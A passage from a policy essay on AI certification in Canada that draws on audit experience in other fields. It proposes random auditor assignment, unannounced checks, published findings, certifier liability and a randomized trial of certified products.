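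Non-experts may be easier to reassure with a certificate than experts. *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a research summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, describes interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users, in which the lay users viewed certification more positively. The experts wanted new checks whenever a system was updated, while the lay users preferred yearly ones. The sample is tiny, but the experts' preference makes more sense for software that changes every month.

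*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites research across several industries showing that audits make companies' claims more credible than self-reporting does. This is probably true, but an audit can also make a false claim more convincing. The reports in Gujarat, for example, would have looked more credible than a plant's own figures.

This suggests aiming certificates at professional buyers, who can read the scope and ask for the test results. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) also argues that a certificate has little commercial effect unless gatekeepers such as purchasing departments use it. But a certificate that helps win big contracts also attracts weak applicants, so the audits need to be good before large customers start to demand certificates.

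### Making a certificate harder to earn undeservedly

The most useful change would be to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. The owner of a certification scheme could collect a standard fee from every applicant, keep a list of qualified auditors, and assign one at random. The auditors would still be private, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that private auditors can earn higher salaries and grow in number faster than government inspectors. The scheme owner would have to set the fee high enough for a proper audit, or auditors would cut corners, as they did in Gujarat.

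Random assignment would be difficult in Canada today because there are so few accredited certifiers for AI. Some companies also need an auditor who knows their field, and a voluntary scheme can't stop a company from buying a certificate somewhere else. SCC could start with repeat checks, which don't need a large market. A second auditor could visit one client in ten, draw a new sample of AI systems and compare the findings with the first auditor's. SCC could then measure each certifier's accuracy and reward good certifiers with fewer checks.

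Unannounced checks are easier for many AI products than for factories. The certifier can open an ordinary customer account and submit test cases that look like everyday use, so the supplier can't prepare a special version for the certifier. The supplier would have to agree to this in its contract. Such checks work less well for a tool that runs only inside hospitals, where the certifier would need a hospital's help and patient privacy would limit what the certifier could see.

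Certifiers should also publish more than the names of certificate holders. Buyers would learn a lot from the number of systems the auditor sampled, the serious nonconformities found and the applicants refused. A certifier can reasonably leave out trade secrets and security holes, which companies will object to revealing. A more serious problem is that companies might avoid the certifiers that report the most faults, so publication works best when companies can't pick their auditor. Edelman suggests publishing complaints about certificate holders too, as the US government does for airlines. This would make it harder for a certifier to dismiss thousands of complaints unnoticed.

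A certifier that withdraws a certificate usually loses a customer, which may explain why TRUSTe did it so rarely. Scheme rules can reduce the temptation to leave a certificate in place by making suspension automatic in some cases, as the draft scheme for the loan-advice tool does. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the client should decide the other cases.

Liability would give certifiers another reason to be careful. Edelman proposes making them pay for their most obvious mistakes if they failed to take reasonable care. This would have helped the women with PIP implants, who had no solvent manufacturer to sue. Liability would also raise the price of audits, and certifiers might turn away the riskiest products, which need checking most. A limit on damages would ease that problem. Some liability seems fair, particularly if companies can use a favourable audit to defend themselves in court.

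### How far this evidence applies to AI

No study yet seems to link AI certification to fewer incidents. SCC's pilot measured a questionnaire score at one company, and the label experiments measured what people thought of a product, not how well it worked. Anyone who claims that ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI safer is therefore relying on evidence from other fields.

The Gujarat results probably apply most directly to AI, because AI companies also choose and pay their auditors. AI auditors may even have more room to be lenient, because ISO/IEC 42001 leaves much more to their judgement than a numerical limit on air pollution does. The experience with privacy seals is most relevant to a consumer mark such as the one Ottawa has promised, especially if the mark relies on suppliers' descriptions of their own products.

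The 20 per cent fall in workplace injuries is less likely to carry over to AI. Employers have known for decades how to prevent most common injuries, so better procedures help. They also see the injured worker and bear part of the cost. A company that sells hiring software may never hear from the applicants its software wrongly ranks last, and nobody yet knows how to prevent every kind of failure in a large AI model.

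For now, an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is modest evidence that a supplier is organised and willing to undergo outside scrutiny. That is a reasonable basis for shortlisting the supplier, but a buyer who would have tested the tool without the certificate should still test it.

Better evidence will be hard to get from incidents alone. Suppose 10 per cent of uncertified AI suppliers have a serious incident in a given year, and certification cuts that by a fifth, to 8 per cent. A study would need about 3,200 suppliers of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. There may not be that many certified suppliers, and companies don't yet count incidents the same way, whereas the American researchers could use injury figures that the government had collected for decades.

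Testing the products directly would need far fewer companies, since each product can go through hundreds of test cases. If the federal government subsidised certification for small suppliers and had more applicants than money, it could draw lots to decide who went first. A year later, an independent laboratory could run the same hidden tests on both groups' products without knowing which suppliers had been certified. The government could do this with a few dozen suppliers before it puts its name on a certification mark.
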